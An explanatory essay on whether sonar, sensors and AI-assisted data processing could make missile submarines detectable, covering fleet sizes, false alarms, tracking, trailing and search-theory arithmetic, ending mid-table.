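# Will the oceans become transparent to ballistic-missile submarines?

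## Missile submarines, how they hide, and what “transparent” would mean

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles and can launch them from under water at targets thousands of kilometres away. An attack submarine (SSN) is also nuclear-powered, but it hunts ships and other submarines and normally carries no nuclear weapons. The crew of a missile submarine on patrol spends weeks or months keeping away from everyone else.

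Governments pay for missile submarines because of second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile silos stay in one place and bombers sit at known airfields, so an enemy planning a surprise attack can aim at both. If two rivals each know that the other could still retaliate, neither gains by shooting first, a condition strategists call mutually assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) attributes the survival of retaliatory forces largely to the difficulty of finding a submarine or a mobile missile launcher and then following it until a weapon arrives. Britain relies on that difficulty to protect its whole arsenal, and the United States relies on it to protect more than half of its deployed warheads. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates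 that submarine missiles carry about 970 of some 1,770 deployed American warheads.

“Transparent oceans” usually refers to the idea that technology will make submarines easy to find. *Billion-dollar coffins?*, a news article prompted by Australia's plan to buy attack submarines, lists the candidate technologies: networks of sensitive sonar, quantum sensors, satellites that spot tiny disturbances of the sea surface, and AI that sifts the data as they arrive. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies in this debate and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only by degrees, so a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Their conclusions differ partly because of physics and engineering, and partly because people use “transparent” for quite different situations.

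### The boats and their numbers

Six countries had 44 missile submarines between them in 2026.

| Country | Boats | At sea at one time | Usual waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 | Open Atlantic and Pacific |
| Russia | 13 | No firm public figure; about 11 available | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk, waters off Kamchatka |
| China | 6 | Often 1, sometimes none | South China Sea, Yellow Sea, perhaps the Bohai |
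| Britain | 4 | At least 1 | Open ocean |
| France | 4 | At least 1 | Open ocean |
| India | 3 | Occasionally 1 | Not public |

Leaving Russia out, that makes roughly ten to fourteen boats at sea on an ordinary day, most of them American.

The American number is the most certain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* describes all eight to ten submarines as on patrol, but Kristensen and colleagues think that only four or five are on “hard alert” in their assigned areas and that the others could reach full alert within hours or days. An attacker would have to find both groups.

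The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) assumes that two of Russia's 13 boats are in maintenance at any time and therefore assigns warheads to 11. Fewer than 11 may be at sea, since an available boat may be tied up at a pier.

China's practice is the hardest to establish. The Pentagon has described Chinese patrols since 2021 as “near-continuous”, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) takes to mean that at least one boat goes out intermittently. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed the entire fleet in port, with four boats at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard in the north. American officials have not publicly confirmed that the boats carry nuclear warheads at sea. The pattern may be changing, as Naval News' *China’s Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence*, written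 after a missile test on 6 July 2026, reports that two more boats should enter service soon.

Britain has kept at least one armed boat "undetected on patrol" since April 1969, according to the UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet*. This is the government's own claim, and a foreign navy that had followed a British boat would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. The strain of keeping a boat at sea shows in the length of British patrols, which took 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and now reportedly last between 150 and 200, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*. France operates on the same scale from a base at Île Longue on its Atlantic coast. India is a newcomer whose third boat reportedly entered service in April 2026.

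The largest missile submarines are close to 170 metres long and about 13 metres across, according to Stefanick (2025) in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of Chinese, Russian and American boats. On patrol, missile submarines move at a few knots. At five knots, or about nine kilometres an hour, a boat still travels more than 200 kilometres in a day. British boats patrol hundreds of metres down, according to Forces News' *Preserve peace, prevent war*. Depth and low speed help hide a submarine by sharply reducing the traces that such a large hull leaves at the surface.

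### Sonar, decibels and false alarms

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance. Sound carries much further, so navies look for submarines mainly with sonar, which comes in two kinds.

Passive sonar detects a submarine by the noise it makes, without emitting any sound that would reveal the listener. A nuclear submarine's noise comes from its propeller and from the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. An array of underwater microphones can pick up this noise and give its direction, and the listening vessel can then manoeuvre to work out the submarine's position. Builders respond by mounting machinery so that its vibration does not reach the hull and by designing quieter propellers. Stefanick judges that the builders are winning, because passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar and signal processing. In 2009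 the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic. The accident is consistent with both boats being very hard to hear even at close range, but it is weak evidence about what a determined search could do, because neither crew was hunting.

Active sonar sends out a powerful pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It can detect a silent target, so it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can hear the echo, which gives it time to turn away. Coatings that absorb sound also weaken the echo. Navies can put senders and receivers in different places, called multistatic sonar, so that only the senders reveal their positions.

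Engineers measure sound in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. A difference of 20 decibels is a factor of 100, and 30 is a factor of 1,000. Underwater decibels use a different reference level from those in air, so 120 decibels underwater is a very different sound level from 120 decibels in air. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites an estimate that China's first Type 094 boats were two orders of magnitude louder than the stealthiest Russian or American ones. If that comparison refers to sound power, the difference is 20 decibels.

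Whether anyone hears the submarine depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of its sound compared with the background noise of waves, shipping and marine life. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and at minus 20 the background is a hundred times stronger. Listeners can detect a signal weaker than the background by listening for longer or using a longer array. But a long array needs a long vessel or careful towing, a long wait may be useless when the situation is changing, and the sea scrambles sound over time and distance.

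The last step is for a computer to judge whether each piece of data shows a submarine. It can miss a real one or mistake noise for one, and making the system more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Stefanick points out that a search of a large, noisy ocean involves thousands or millions of these judgements every hour. At a million an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would still give operators ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, in an ocean that may hold a dozen real missile submarines. To keep the reports usable, they have to lower the sensitivity, and the system then misses submarines with faint signals.

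### Dispersal and bastions

American missile submarines hide by dispersing, without escorts, across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. They can do this because their missiles have a range of more than 12,000 kilometres, which lets them stay far from their targets. According to Stefanick, this strategy depends on making the attacker's first task, searching the area, impractical. It also saves the US Navy money, because it doesn't have to tie down destroyers, aircraft and attack submarines as escorts. Britain and France also send their boats into the open ocean, but each has only about one out at a time, compared with eight or ten American boats.

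Russia and China mostly keep their missile submarines in bastions, home waters that their own forces defend. Both countries have had noisier submarines than the United States, and American allies near their ports can watch for departures, so they cannot count on a vast search area to hide their boats. They try to make the bastions deadly for an enemy to search, using attack submarines, surface ships, aircraft, land-based air defences, mines and seabed sensors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Chinese missile submarines in the South China Sea typically appear to travel with warships and aircraft for protection.

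Defending a bastion ties up ships and aircraft that a navy would like to use for other things, and staying inside it limits what the submarines' missiles can reach. China's newest submarine missile flies about 10,000 kilometres, which is enough to hit the northwestern states from China's northern waters but too short to reach any part of the continental United States from the South China Sea. To threaten Washington, D.C., a submarine would have to leave the protected waters and sail past northeastern Japan.

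The noise level of a country's submarines can also change. Stefanick infers from American official statements that Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. The evidence on China conflicts. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's Type 094 missile submarine as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while a Chinese source from the same decade rated it as quiet as an American Los Angeles-class attack submarine. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. A country may also combine the two methods, sending boats out of a bastion or back into one as a war develops.

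### What an attacker has to do

Anti-submarine warfare is the business of finding, following and destroying submarines. Most of it protects ships and coasts from attack submarines. It becomes “strategic” when the targets are missile submarines, and the attacker then has to complete six steps for each boat:

1. Search the waters where the submarine might be.
2. Detect it, which means picking its signal out of the background.
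3. Localise it, narrowing a vague contact down to a position.
4. Identify it as a missile submarine and not an attack submarine, a decoy or a whale.
5. Track it, keeping a running estimate of its position as it moves.
6. Strike it with a weapon that arrives before the estimate goes stale.

News reports about new sensors usually concern step two, which is still far from step six. The best-known listening system of the Cold War, the American Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), illustrates the gap. It was a network of microphone arrays on the seabed. Even at their peak, such arrays could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a cooperation body of European armies. That circle covers nearly 30,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium, so after a detection the navy still had to send aircraft to locate the submarine.

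A defender can interfere at every step by jamming, using decoys, or attacking the searchers. Dispersal is meant to defeat the attacker at step one, while a bastion is meant to make it dangerous for the attacker to stay for steps three to six, even if a search succeeds.

Instead of searching the ocean for a submarine, an enemy could in principle attach a beacon to its hull in port and track the signal. Stefanick thinks this very unlikely to work. The attacker would have to get past the guards at the base, where the owner has every advantage, and the owner could also hear any signal strong enough to reach a distant enemy. Underwater robots that inspect ships' hulls already exist and could look for such beacons.

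### Two meanings of “transparent”

Local transparency means that a navy often detects submarines in some waters, such as a strait or the approaches to a port. Strategic transparency means that an adversary can locate all or nearly all of a country's patrolling missile submarines at the same time, well enough to destroy them. Despite its alarming title, *Billion-dollar coffins?* forecasts local transparency, in which sensors closely monitor contested sea lanes and coastal waters while the remote deep ocean stays opaque. That forecast is compatible with Sanchez's conclusion that missile submarines will remain safe.

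The words “all or nearly all” matter because a single boat carries so many warheads. Based on estimates by Kristensen and colleagues, an American boat has up to 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each. An attacker who sank nine out of ten boats would still face around 90 warheads from the tenth.

Whether the oceans will become transparent can't be answered without specifying whose submarines an attacker is trying to find. If Britain has one boat at sea, the attacker needs to find only that boat, but must still search the open ocean for it. If the United States has ten at sea, the attacker must find all ten at the same moment in two oceans. On 8 March 2026, an attacker would have had no Chinese boats to find at sea, because all of them were in port, where Stefanick assumes that satellites can see them.

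Whether a submarine can be found depends just as much on where it is and who is looking for it. The United States has allies along the routes out of Chinese and Russian ports. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Western officials have said privately that American, Japanese, Australian and British forces already try to track Chinese missile submarines. China has no comparable set of allies near the American bases in Washington State and Georgia. Even if the US Navy could follow every Chinese missile submarine out of Hainan, that would not mean anyone could find an American one in the mid-Pacific.

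The answer also depends on the date, because both missile submarines and the forces hunting them change. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines, and its published strategy was to send them into Soviet bastions. By late 2022 it had 50, and it had to consider China's submarines as well as Russia's. In a forecast covering three named countries, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Because the forecast specifies the countries and the period, evidence can count for or against it.

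## From one detection to every submarine held at risk

A navy holds a missile submarine at risk when it knows the boat's position continuously and has a weapon close enough to sink it at short notice. A single detection gives the navy only a position that immediately starts going out of date, for a contact that may not be a submarine. To threaten a country's second strike, the navy must turn such contacts into current, reliable positions for every boat on patrol at the same time.

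### A thousand false contacts

Suppose a navy divides ten million square kilometres of ocean into squares one kilometre across and tests each square once. If its sensors raise a false alarm in one in every 10,000 empty squares, the scan produces 1,000 false contacts. Perhaps ten submarines are in the same waters. Even if the sensors detect all ten, the operators have 1,010 contacts to sort through, each with about a 1% chance of being a submarine.

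The operators can shorten the list by raising the detection threshold, the signal strength at which the computer reports a contact. At one false alarm per million squares, the scan would produce only ten false contacts. But raising the threshold also means missing more submarines, as Fortmann, Bar-Shalom and Scheffe explain in *Detection Thresholds for Multi-Target Tracking in Clutter*. The loss depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, so the navy would miss more detections of a quiet modern missile submarine than of a loud boat.

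A second look also helps, because random noise seldom causes a false alarm twice in the same square. If submarines stood still, rechecking the 1,000 suspect squares would remove nearly all the false contacts. But a submarine will have moved by the second look, so the navy has to check every square it could have reached.

### How quickly a position goes stale

A boat moving at 5 knots covers 9.26 kilometres in an hour. If the navy knows exactly where the boat was but not which way it went, the boat could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time elapsed. The last column below applies the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to that circle.

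| Time since the contact | Radius | Area of uncertainty | Average number of false alarms inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 km | 270 sq km | 0.03 |
| 6 hours | 56 km | 9,700 sq km | 1 |
| 24 hours | 222 km | 155,000 sq km | 16 |

When the delay quadruples, the area grows sixteenfold. After six hours the circle is slightly larger than Cyprus, and after a day it is about the size of the US state of Georgia. These figures understate the search area because they assume the first detection gives the submarine's exact position. If it locates the submarine only to within 97 kilometres, as SOSUS did, the area after six hours is about 73,000 square kilometres.

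Firing ordinary torpedoes into such an area is hopeless, and covering it with nuclear weapons would take a great many of them. If, for illustration, a nuclear depth charge destroys any submarine within five kilometres, an attacker targeting a single boat would need more than 120 of them to cover the six-hour circle and about 2,000 to cover the 24-hour one.

So the attacker has to search again, this time inside the circle. *Incorporating Performance Prediction Uncertainty into Detection and Tracking* (2019), a paper on aircraft sonar, points out that a large area of uncertainty uses up flying time and sonobuoys, the floating microphones dropped into the sea. The crew must use both before it has the firm identification it needs to launch a weapon.

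An aircraft may locate a submarine and still be unable to sink it. According to FPRI's *A Crown Jewel in Peril* (2026), some aircraft can detect a submarine under Arctic ice by the disturbance its hull causes in Earth's magnetic field, but their weapons cannot break through thick pack ice.

### Turning contacts into tracks

A contact report contains a time, an estimated position and an area of uncertainty. When later contacts fit the movement of one submarine, a computer can link them into a track, which also gives an estimated course and speed. The computer has to determine which existing track each new contact belongs to, and Stefanick describes this as a major difficulty for practical systems.

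Trackers have to start tracks from contacts that may well be false. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018), a study of radar in cities, describes a common procedure. Every detection that matches no existing track starts a tentative one, and a second detection gives it a speed and direction. Trackers usually drop a tentative track after two scans in a row without a match. The same logic applies at sea, where the scans may be much further apart.

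The table shows the results of the simplest possible rule, which links each contact to every new one that a 5-knot boat could have reached. With hourly scans, the 1,000 false contacts form only about 27 false pairs, and after another scan less than one false chain is left on average. With a scan every six hours, each false contact has about one false match, so the number of false chains stays near 1,000. With one scan a day, the 1,000 contacts grow into some 15,500 false chains after the second scan and 240,000 after the third. A real submarine's track branches in the same way, because about 16 false contacts also lie within reach of its last position.

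Good trackers do better than this. Once they have a course and speed, they can search a smaller area, at least until the submarine turns, and they can compare the character of the sound. But when a track is uncertain, the tracker must accept contacts from a wider area. That area contains more false alarms, and each one the tracker accepts makes the track more uncertain. Fortmann and colleagues put this feedback into equations and found that, at some combinations of low detection rate and high false-alarm rate, the estimate appears to become unstable and the error keeps growing.

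More computing power does not remove the limit. A faster computer can examine all 240,000 chains, but if a false chain fits the measurements as well as the real one, no calculation on the same data can tell them apart. The limit depends on the sensors, the water and the target's behaviour, and Stefanick warns against stating a general figure. Some published tests are much easier than the ocean example. *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements* (2026), which simulates radio sensors, treats two false alarms per scan as moderate.

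A navy can extend the limit by scanning more often, adding sensors that make independent errors, or learning from other intelligence how many submarines are at sea. Better software also helps. In simulations with many false alarms, the machine-learning tracker in *Deep Uncertainty-aware Tracking for Maneuvering Targets* (2024) outperformed a standard method that relies on fixed models of motion.

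Another approach is to wait before deciding what counts as a contact. A track-before-detect system adds up faint responses from several sensors over time and reports a submarine only when those responses fit a plausible path. *Incorporating Performance Prediction Uncertainty into Detection and Tracking* describes one that works with an active sonar. The sonar's designers had hoped to find submarines with a single ping, but this has not proved reliable. Communication makes track-before-detect difficult at sea, because the sensors must send some or all of their raw data instead of tiny contact reports, and an enemy can jam or cut the links.

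### Following one boat

An attacker can avoid relying on stale positions by trailing the submarine continuously. The CIA's *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force* (1971), a declassified intelligence memorandum, lists two requirements for trailing another submarine: enough speed, and sonar that can keep continuous contact. If the follower picks up the missile submarine as it leaves port, it also doesn't have to search for it at sea.

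To stay secret, a follower has to use passive sonar, which gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. A boat five kilometres away that crosses the follower's line of sight at 5 knots changes bearing at the same rate as a boat ten kilometres away crossing at 10 knots. To tell them apart, the follower has to change course and measure how the bearing changes, because its own movement shifts the bearing of a near target more than that of a distant one. Zigzagging lengthens the follower's path, so it must move faster than the submarine ahead to keep up.

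A follower can easily outrun a missile submarine on patrol, which moves at only a few knots, but doing so quietly is harder. Stefanick concludes that a follower with no advantage in either noise or speed cannot rely on trailing for long. American attack submarines had both advantages when they trailed Soviet boats in the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead in quietness over Russia or China. FPRI notes that trailing by sound is also unreliable at the edge of the Arctic ice, where breaking ice creates noise and distorts sound.

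The CIA estimated that the Soviet Victor-class attack submarine could reach about 32 knots, which made it the fastest in service, but judged it too noisy to trail another submarine secretly. It could still have trailed one openly using active sonar, though the target would have known. The CIA expected Moscow to avoid doing this to several American missile submarines at once, because Washington would see an immediate threat to its deterrent.

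According to GeoGarage (2017), the Soviet Union claimed in the late 1980s that the Victor-class K-147 had secretly followed an American missile submarine, probably USS *Simon Bolivar*, for six days. The story links the trail to methods other than sonar. Even if it is accurate, K-147 followed one boat for less than a week. To hold every American boat at sea at risk, the Soviet navy would have needed the same success against all the others.

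Underwater drones might take over the job. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, argues that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them to find and stalk missile submarines, and calls this a matter of “when” rather than “if”. Several drones could work out a target's distance without zigzagging, because bearings taken from two places cross at the target. But the drones have to communicate to combine their bearings, and their signals may reveal them. Stefanick also doubts that, in the next decade or two, drones will have the endurance to keep up with a nuclear submarine. Baker acknowledges that the drones need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar, and calls real-time data transmission from deep water a distant aspiration. The essay gives no detection ranges or endurance figures that would show how close such swarms are to being feasible.

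### Delousing, decoys and tags

A defender can use a third vessel to check whether a hostile submarine is trailing one of its own, which navies call “delousing.” This takes little searching, because a follower has to stay close behind its target. The CIA memorandum describes a possible Soviet example. In December 1970, what may have been a Victor accompanied a missile submarine through the Norwegian Sea, and then probably waited south of Iceland to escort it home in late February.

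A missile submarine can also lead a follower across a field of seabed sensors, even if its crew doesn't know whether anyone is following. The follower must either cross the field or turn away and risk losing contact.

An intruder in a bastion must find a missile submarine before it can trail one, and the defenders' sensors may detect the intruder first. Stefanick calculates the chance of this as the defenders' detection rate divided by the sum of the two sides' rates. If the defenders would detect the intruder at three times the rate at which it would detect the missile submarine, they have a three-in-four chance of detecting it first. They can improve those odds by adding sensors, which is easier for them close to home than for an attacker far from its own coast.

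Decoys exploit the attacker's trouble with false contacts. The simplest is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a real submarine. In shallow water, the high frequencies that might expose the fake fade with distance. A Russian design bureau has advertised a more ambitious decoy, an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Its stated range is 1,400 kilometres. If it could cover that distance at 5 knots, it could pose as a missile submarine for about six days. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works as advertised.

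A decoy's effectiveness depends on how long the attacker takes to recognize it. If the attacker meets a false contact every ten hours of searching and needs one hour to dismiss it, the search takes only about 10% longer. If dismissing each one takes 20 hours, the search takes three times as long. Better identification would therefore make decoys less effective even if it didn't extend detection range.

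An attacker who could attach a beacon, known as a tag, to the hull would bypass all of this. The US Navy surrounds its missile submarines with patrol vessels and armed personnel between port and the place where they dive. A tag that transmitted only once a day would be harder for the owner to hear than a constant one, but just before each signal the submarine could again be anywhere in an area of 155,000 square kilometres.

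### Why the attack has to reach all the boats nearly together

When one missile submarine is sunk, its owner learns that an attack on the deterrent has begun. The government can then order any surviving submarines to fire, leave the area or hunt their pursuers. The attacker therefore needs a current position for every boat and a weapon near each one, and has to get the order to all the hunters at about the same time. Some of those hunters may be submarines, which are hard to contact under water. In 1971 the CIA found no sign that Soviet command systems could meet the “exacting requirements for simultaneously destroying a large portion of the Polaris force”, the American missile submarines of the day.

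Trailing every submarine at once gets much harder as the number of boats grows. Suppose the attacker has a working trail on any given boat 90% of the time, and that the trails fail independently. With ten boats, all ten trails are working at once only 35% of the time. To trail all ten at once 90% of the time, the attacker would have to trail each boat about 99% of the time.

The attacker must know where all the submarines are at the same time, not just find each one eventually. In one of Stefanick's examples, ten attack submarines have a 77% chance of detecting five missile submarines over 180 days. But that figure includes cases where one boat is found in the first week and another in the sixth month, and the attacker would have to keep tracking the first until the other was found.

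The independence of the trails is an assumption, and it may be wrong in either direction. A storm or a cut cable could break several trails at once. An advance in sensing could expose every boat of the same class, so success against one would make success against the others more likely. An attacker would want to know which applied before relying on the arithmetic.

A single surviving submarine can do enormous damage with its 90 or so warheads. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) says one submarine can launch well over 100, which is best read as an upper figure. The submarine must receive an order to fire, so an attacker might also target the government and its transmitters. Missile defences might stop some of what the submarine launched. Relying on either would give the attacker more to get right on the same day.

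### What if the attacker settles for less?

An attacker may be willing to strike without being able to destroy every submarine. Baker suggests that a country with good submarine surveillance could justify a first strike that destroyed “a significant portion” of its enemy's nuclear forces. A government that believed nuclear war was coming anyway might rather face 90 warheads than 900. By that standard, finding nine out of ten American submarines would be a great success, even though the tenth could still destroy dozens of cities.

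This plan is risky because the attacker can't control how many boats escape. If the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each of ten boats, one survives on average, but there is about a 26% chance that two or more do. The attacker would also have to deal with US land-based missiles and bombers at the same time. A partial strike makes sense only to leaders who already think war is nearly certain, as they might in a crisis.

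The attacker also needs to hold the boats at risk for only a few hours, rather than months, and can choose when. In the example above, all ten trails are working at once 35% of the time, which would give an attacker prepared to wait frequent opportunities, though not a constant threat. The attacker would still need to be sure that all ten tracks were real submarines, not decoys.

Such confidence has some precedent. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that American forces knew where the Soviet missile submarines were and had an attack submarine following each one at sea. He felt able to “do something quite serious to the Soviet SSBN force on very short notice”. Nobody tested this, and the recollection comes from an officer on the side doing the trailing. But in his account, the US held the whole force at risk by trailing submarines individually, without a transparent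 ocean.

Many missile submarines are not at sea, which also helps the attacker. The United States has eight to ten of its 14 boats out, leaving four to six in port or under repair, where missiles can hit them. Russia also takes an interest in the approaches to these ports. Marine Technology Magazine (2026) reports that *Yantar*, a Russian ship that carries deep-diving vehicles, has appeared off the southeastern United States near Kings Bay, one of the two American missile-submarine bases.

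Sending more boats to sea in a crisis reduces this exposure, but it takes time, and a rival may read the departures as preparation for an attack. The departures also give waiting attack submarines a chance to start trailing the boats. The problem is worst for China, whose missile submarines are sometimes all in port at once. But in a war over Taiwan, American attack submarines would have other urgent work, including protecting aircraft carriers, and any that were following missile submarines would be unavailable for it.

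Britain and France may each have only one boat at sea. An attacker who could hold that boat at risk for a few hours would need only one trail to destroy it and the boats in port at nearly the same time.

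## How many ships or sensors it takes to cover a patrol area

An attacker who has lost track of a missile submarine, or never found it, has to search for it. How long that takes depends on the size of the area, the number of searchers, their speed and their sweep width, which is the width of the strip each one effectively searches. Two formulas connect these quantities.

### Still targets and moving ones

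An attack submarine that detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side has a sweep width of 20 kilometres. At 10 kilometres an hour, it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. If the target stays still, the attack submarine can search the area in parallel strips in A/(Wv) hours, where A is the area, W the sweep width and v the attack submarine's speed. It has a 50% chance of finding the target by the halfway point and is certain to find it by the end.

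Real sonar has no exact range limit, but the same formula works using the average chance of detection. A sonar that detects half of the submarines passing within 20 kilometres and none beyond has a sweep width of 20 kilometres, the same as one that detects all of them within 10 kilometres and none beyond.

A moving submarine can slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered, so the searcher may do little better than by looking in random places. Divide such a search into 100 steps that each cover 1% of the area. Each step has a 99% chance of missing the submarine, and the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. After sweeping an area as large as the whole patrol zone, the searcher has found the submarine only 63% of the time. Making the steps ever smaller leads to the formula for random search:

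P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

Here P is the probability of detection after t hours, and exp is the exponential function. The fraction Wvt/A is the coverage, the area swept divided by the area of the patrol zone. A 95% chance of detection requires a coverage of 3, which takes three times as long as one full sweep for a stationary target. A 99% chance requires a coverage of 4.6, and the chance never reaches 100%, however long the search lasts.

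The formula comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on submarine hunting for the US Navy in the Second World War. In a Japanese survey of search theory, Kishi and Iida (岸 and 飯田) trace the field to a wartime research group under Philip Morse that first concentrated on anti-submarine operations. Koopman edited the group's report, *Search and Screening*, which the Navy at first kept secret.

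How well Koopman's formula fits a real submarine depends on how the submarine moves. *A Mathematical Model for Calculating Non-Detection Probability of a Random Tour Target* (Abd El-Fadeel, 1985) models a target that travels in straight legs and turns at random. The results approach Koopman's formula when the legs are long compared with the width of the area. When the legs are very short, the target moves like a drifting particle and a different formula is needed. Neither formula accounts for a crew that hears the hunter coming and turns away, which would lengthen the search.

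### Ten hunters against five submarines

Stefanick applies this arithmetic to an American campaign in a Russian or Chinese bastion. Each bastion covers about three million square kilometres and holds five missile submarines on patrol. Each missile submarine keeps to its own box of 600,000 square kilometres, and the US Navy knows the boundaries. Ten attack submarines search the bastion, two to a box. Each can detect a target within 10 kilometres and travels at 10 kilometres an hour, which keeps it quiet and lets it navigate in shallow water.

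Each pair of hunters sweeps 9,600 square kilometres a day. If the missile submarines stay still, the hunters finish searching the boxes and find all five in 63 days. If they move at a few kilometres an hour, each search takes about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of success, and the chance that all five have succeeded by then is 0.95⁵, or 77%. After 60 days, the chance that the hunters have found all five is about 10%, and the chance that they have found just one or two is 28%.

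Most of the assumptions favour the hunters. Their sonar is assumed to detect every submarine in range and never raise a false alarm, and nobody is assumed to try to stop them. Running the campaign in both bastions at once would also take 20 of the roughly 50 American attack submarines.

The detection range is the least certain number. Stefanick chose 10 kilometres, from near the low end of a Chinese estimate for deeper water, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The table shows the random-search formula's results for the same campaign, with one assumption changed at a time.

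| Assumption changed | Chance of finding a given boat within 60 days | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 9% |
| Detection range of 5 km | 38% | 1% |
| Detection range of 20 km, or twice as many hunters | 85% | 45% |
| Boxes a third as large | 94% | 75% |
| Detection range of 50 km | 99% | 96% |

A fivefold increase in detection range would turn a two-month campaign from a likely failure into a likely success. Using five times as many attack submarines would do the same, but that would take 50 of them for one bastion. Submarines can also raise their sweep rate by going faster, though a faster submarine makes more noise and its sonar picks up less.

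Even with a 96% chance of finding all five submarines, the hunters would have to keep tracking the first ones they found while they searched for the rest.

### Knowing where to look

Better intelligence can replace hunters only if it shrinks the area they have to search. In Stefanick's campaign, the known boxes help less than they seem to, because ten hunters roaming the whole bastion would sweep the same share of it each day as two hunters sweep of one box.

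Knowing where the boxes are does help if hunters can leave a box once one of them has found the boat there. Suppose each hunter that finds a boat has to stay and follow it. Hunters that don't know the boxes need an average of about 205 days to find the last of the five boats, compared with about 81 days if they know the boxes and can move instantly to those where no boat has been found. In practice, moving would take time, and the hunters would have to learn of each other's successes while submerged.

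The best information an attacker can have is the time and place of a submarine's departure, but it soon loses its value. Washburn and Hohzaki, in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, analyse the search for a submarine fleeing a known position. The hunters cover ground at a constant rate while the area where the submarine could be keeps growing, so their chance of finding it in any given hour keeps falling. Their total chance of success has a ceiling, however long they search.

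If a submarine leaves at 5 knots in an unknown direction and ten of Stefanick's hunters arrive six hours late, they have at most a 71% chance of ever finding it by this method. The maximum falls to 27% if they arrive a day late and 10% if they arrive three days late. A coast improves their odds by limiting where the submarine can go. In an enclosed sea, the area the submarine could be in eventually stops growing, and the search becomes the ordinary kind described above.

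A hunter that waits outside a port can follow a missile submarine as it leaves, without having to search for it. Stefanick therefore considers trailing from peacetime onwards the most plausible way to threaten a missile submarine force, although it would occupy a very large part of the attack submarine fleet. If an attacker could reliably start a trail at every departure and keep it, the time needed to search a patrol area would no longer protect the submarines. But the defender knows where the hunters have to wait, and can concentrate its own sensors and ships there.

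### How missile range sets the size of the ocean

A missile submarine has to stay within range of its targets. The area within range grows roughly with the square of the missile's range, so doubling the range can give the submarine up to four times as much sea to hide in. The increase is smaller where some of the added area is land, and at very long ranges the curve of the Earth also reduces it.

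The official range of the American Trident II missile is 4,000 nautical miles, or about 7,400 kilometres. Other estimates exceed 7,000 nautical miles, depending on the payload assumed. Stefanick uses 5,500 nautical miles, about 10,200 kilometres, and finds that at that range American submarines can patrol more than 20 million square nautical miles (about 69 million square kilometres) in the Atlantic and Pacific. This is about 23 times the size of the bastion in the campaign.

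Longer missile range lets a bastion fleet threaten more targets without leaving its home waters, though it doesn't make those waters any larger. Stefanick expects China to be able to strike more of the continental United States from its bastions within 20 years.

The next table covers larger areas with the same ten hunters and 20-kilometre sweep width. Its last column gives the number of hunters needed for a 95% chance of finding a given boat within 77 days, the average length of an American patrol.

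| Area | Full sweep, target still | 95% chance, target moving | Hunters needed within one patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million sq km (one bastion) | 63 days | 6 months | 24 |
| 10 million sq km | 7 months | 1.7 years | 81 |
| 69 million sq km (American patrol waters) | 3.9 years | 11.7 years | About 560 |

In the largest area, the missile submarine would complete several patrols before ten hunters were likely to find it. An attacker would need about eleven times as many attack submarines as the US Navy has. Even with a detection range of 50 kilometres, it would need more than 100, and that would be enough for only one detection at some point during the patrol.

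The searching required grows much more slowly than the number of missile submarines. A 95% chance of finding one boat takes a coverage of 3.0, while a 95% chance of finding all of ten takes 5.3. Finding a lone British submarine would therefore take more than half as much searching as finding all of ten American ones in the same waters. Fleet size matters much more afterwards, when the attacker has to keep track of every boat at once.

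### Covering the sea with fixed sensors

An attacker could instead cover the ocean with sensors that leave no gaps. A submarine would then always be within range of at least one sensor, and the attacker wouldn't have to search for it.

Each sensor covers a circle, and the circles must overlap to leave no gaps. A honeycomb layout needs the fewest sensors, with each one at the centre of a hexagon whose corners lie at the limit of its range. Each hexagon has an area of about 2.6 times the range squared. Dividing the patrol area of 10 million square kilometres by the area of one hexagon gives the number of sensors.

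| Detection range | Area per sensor | Sensors for 10 million sq km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2.6 sq km | 3.8 million |
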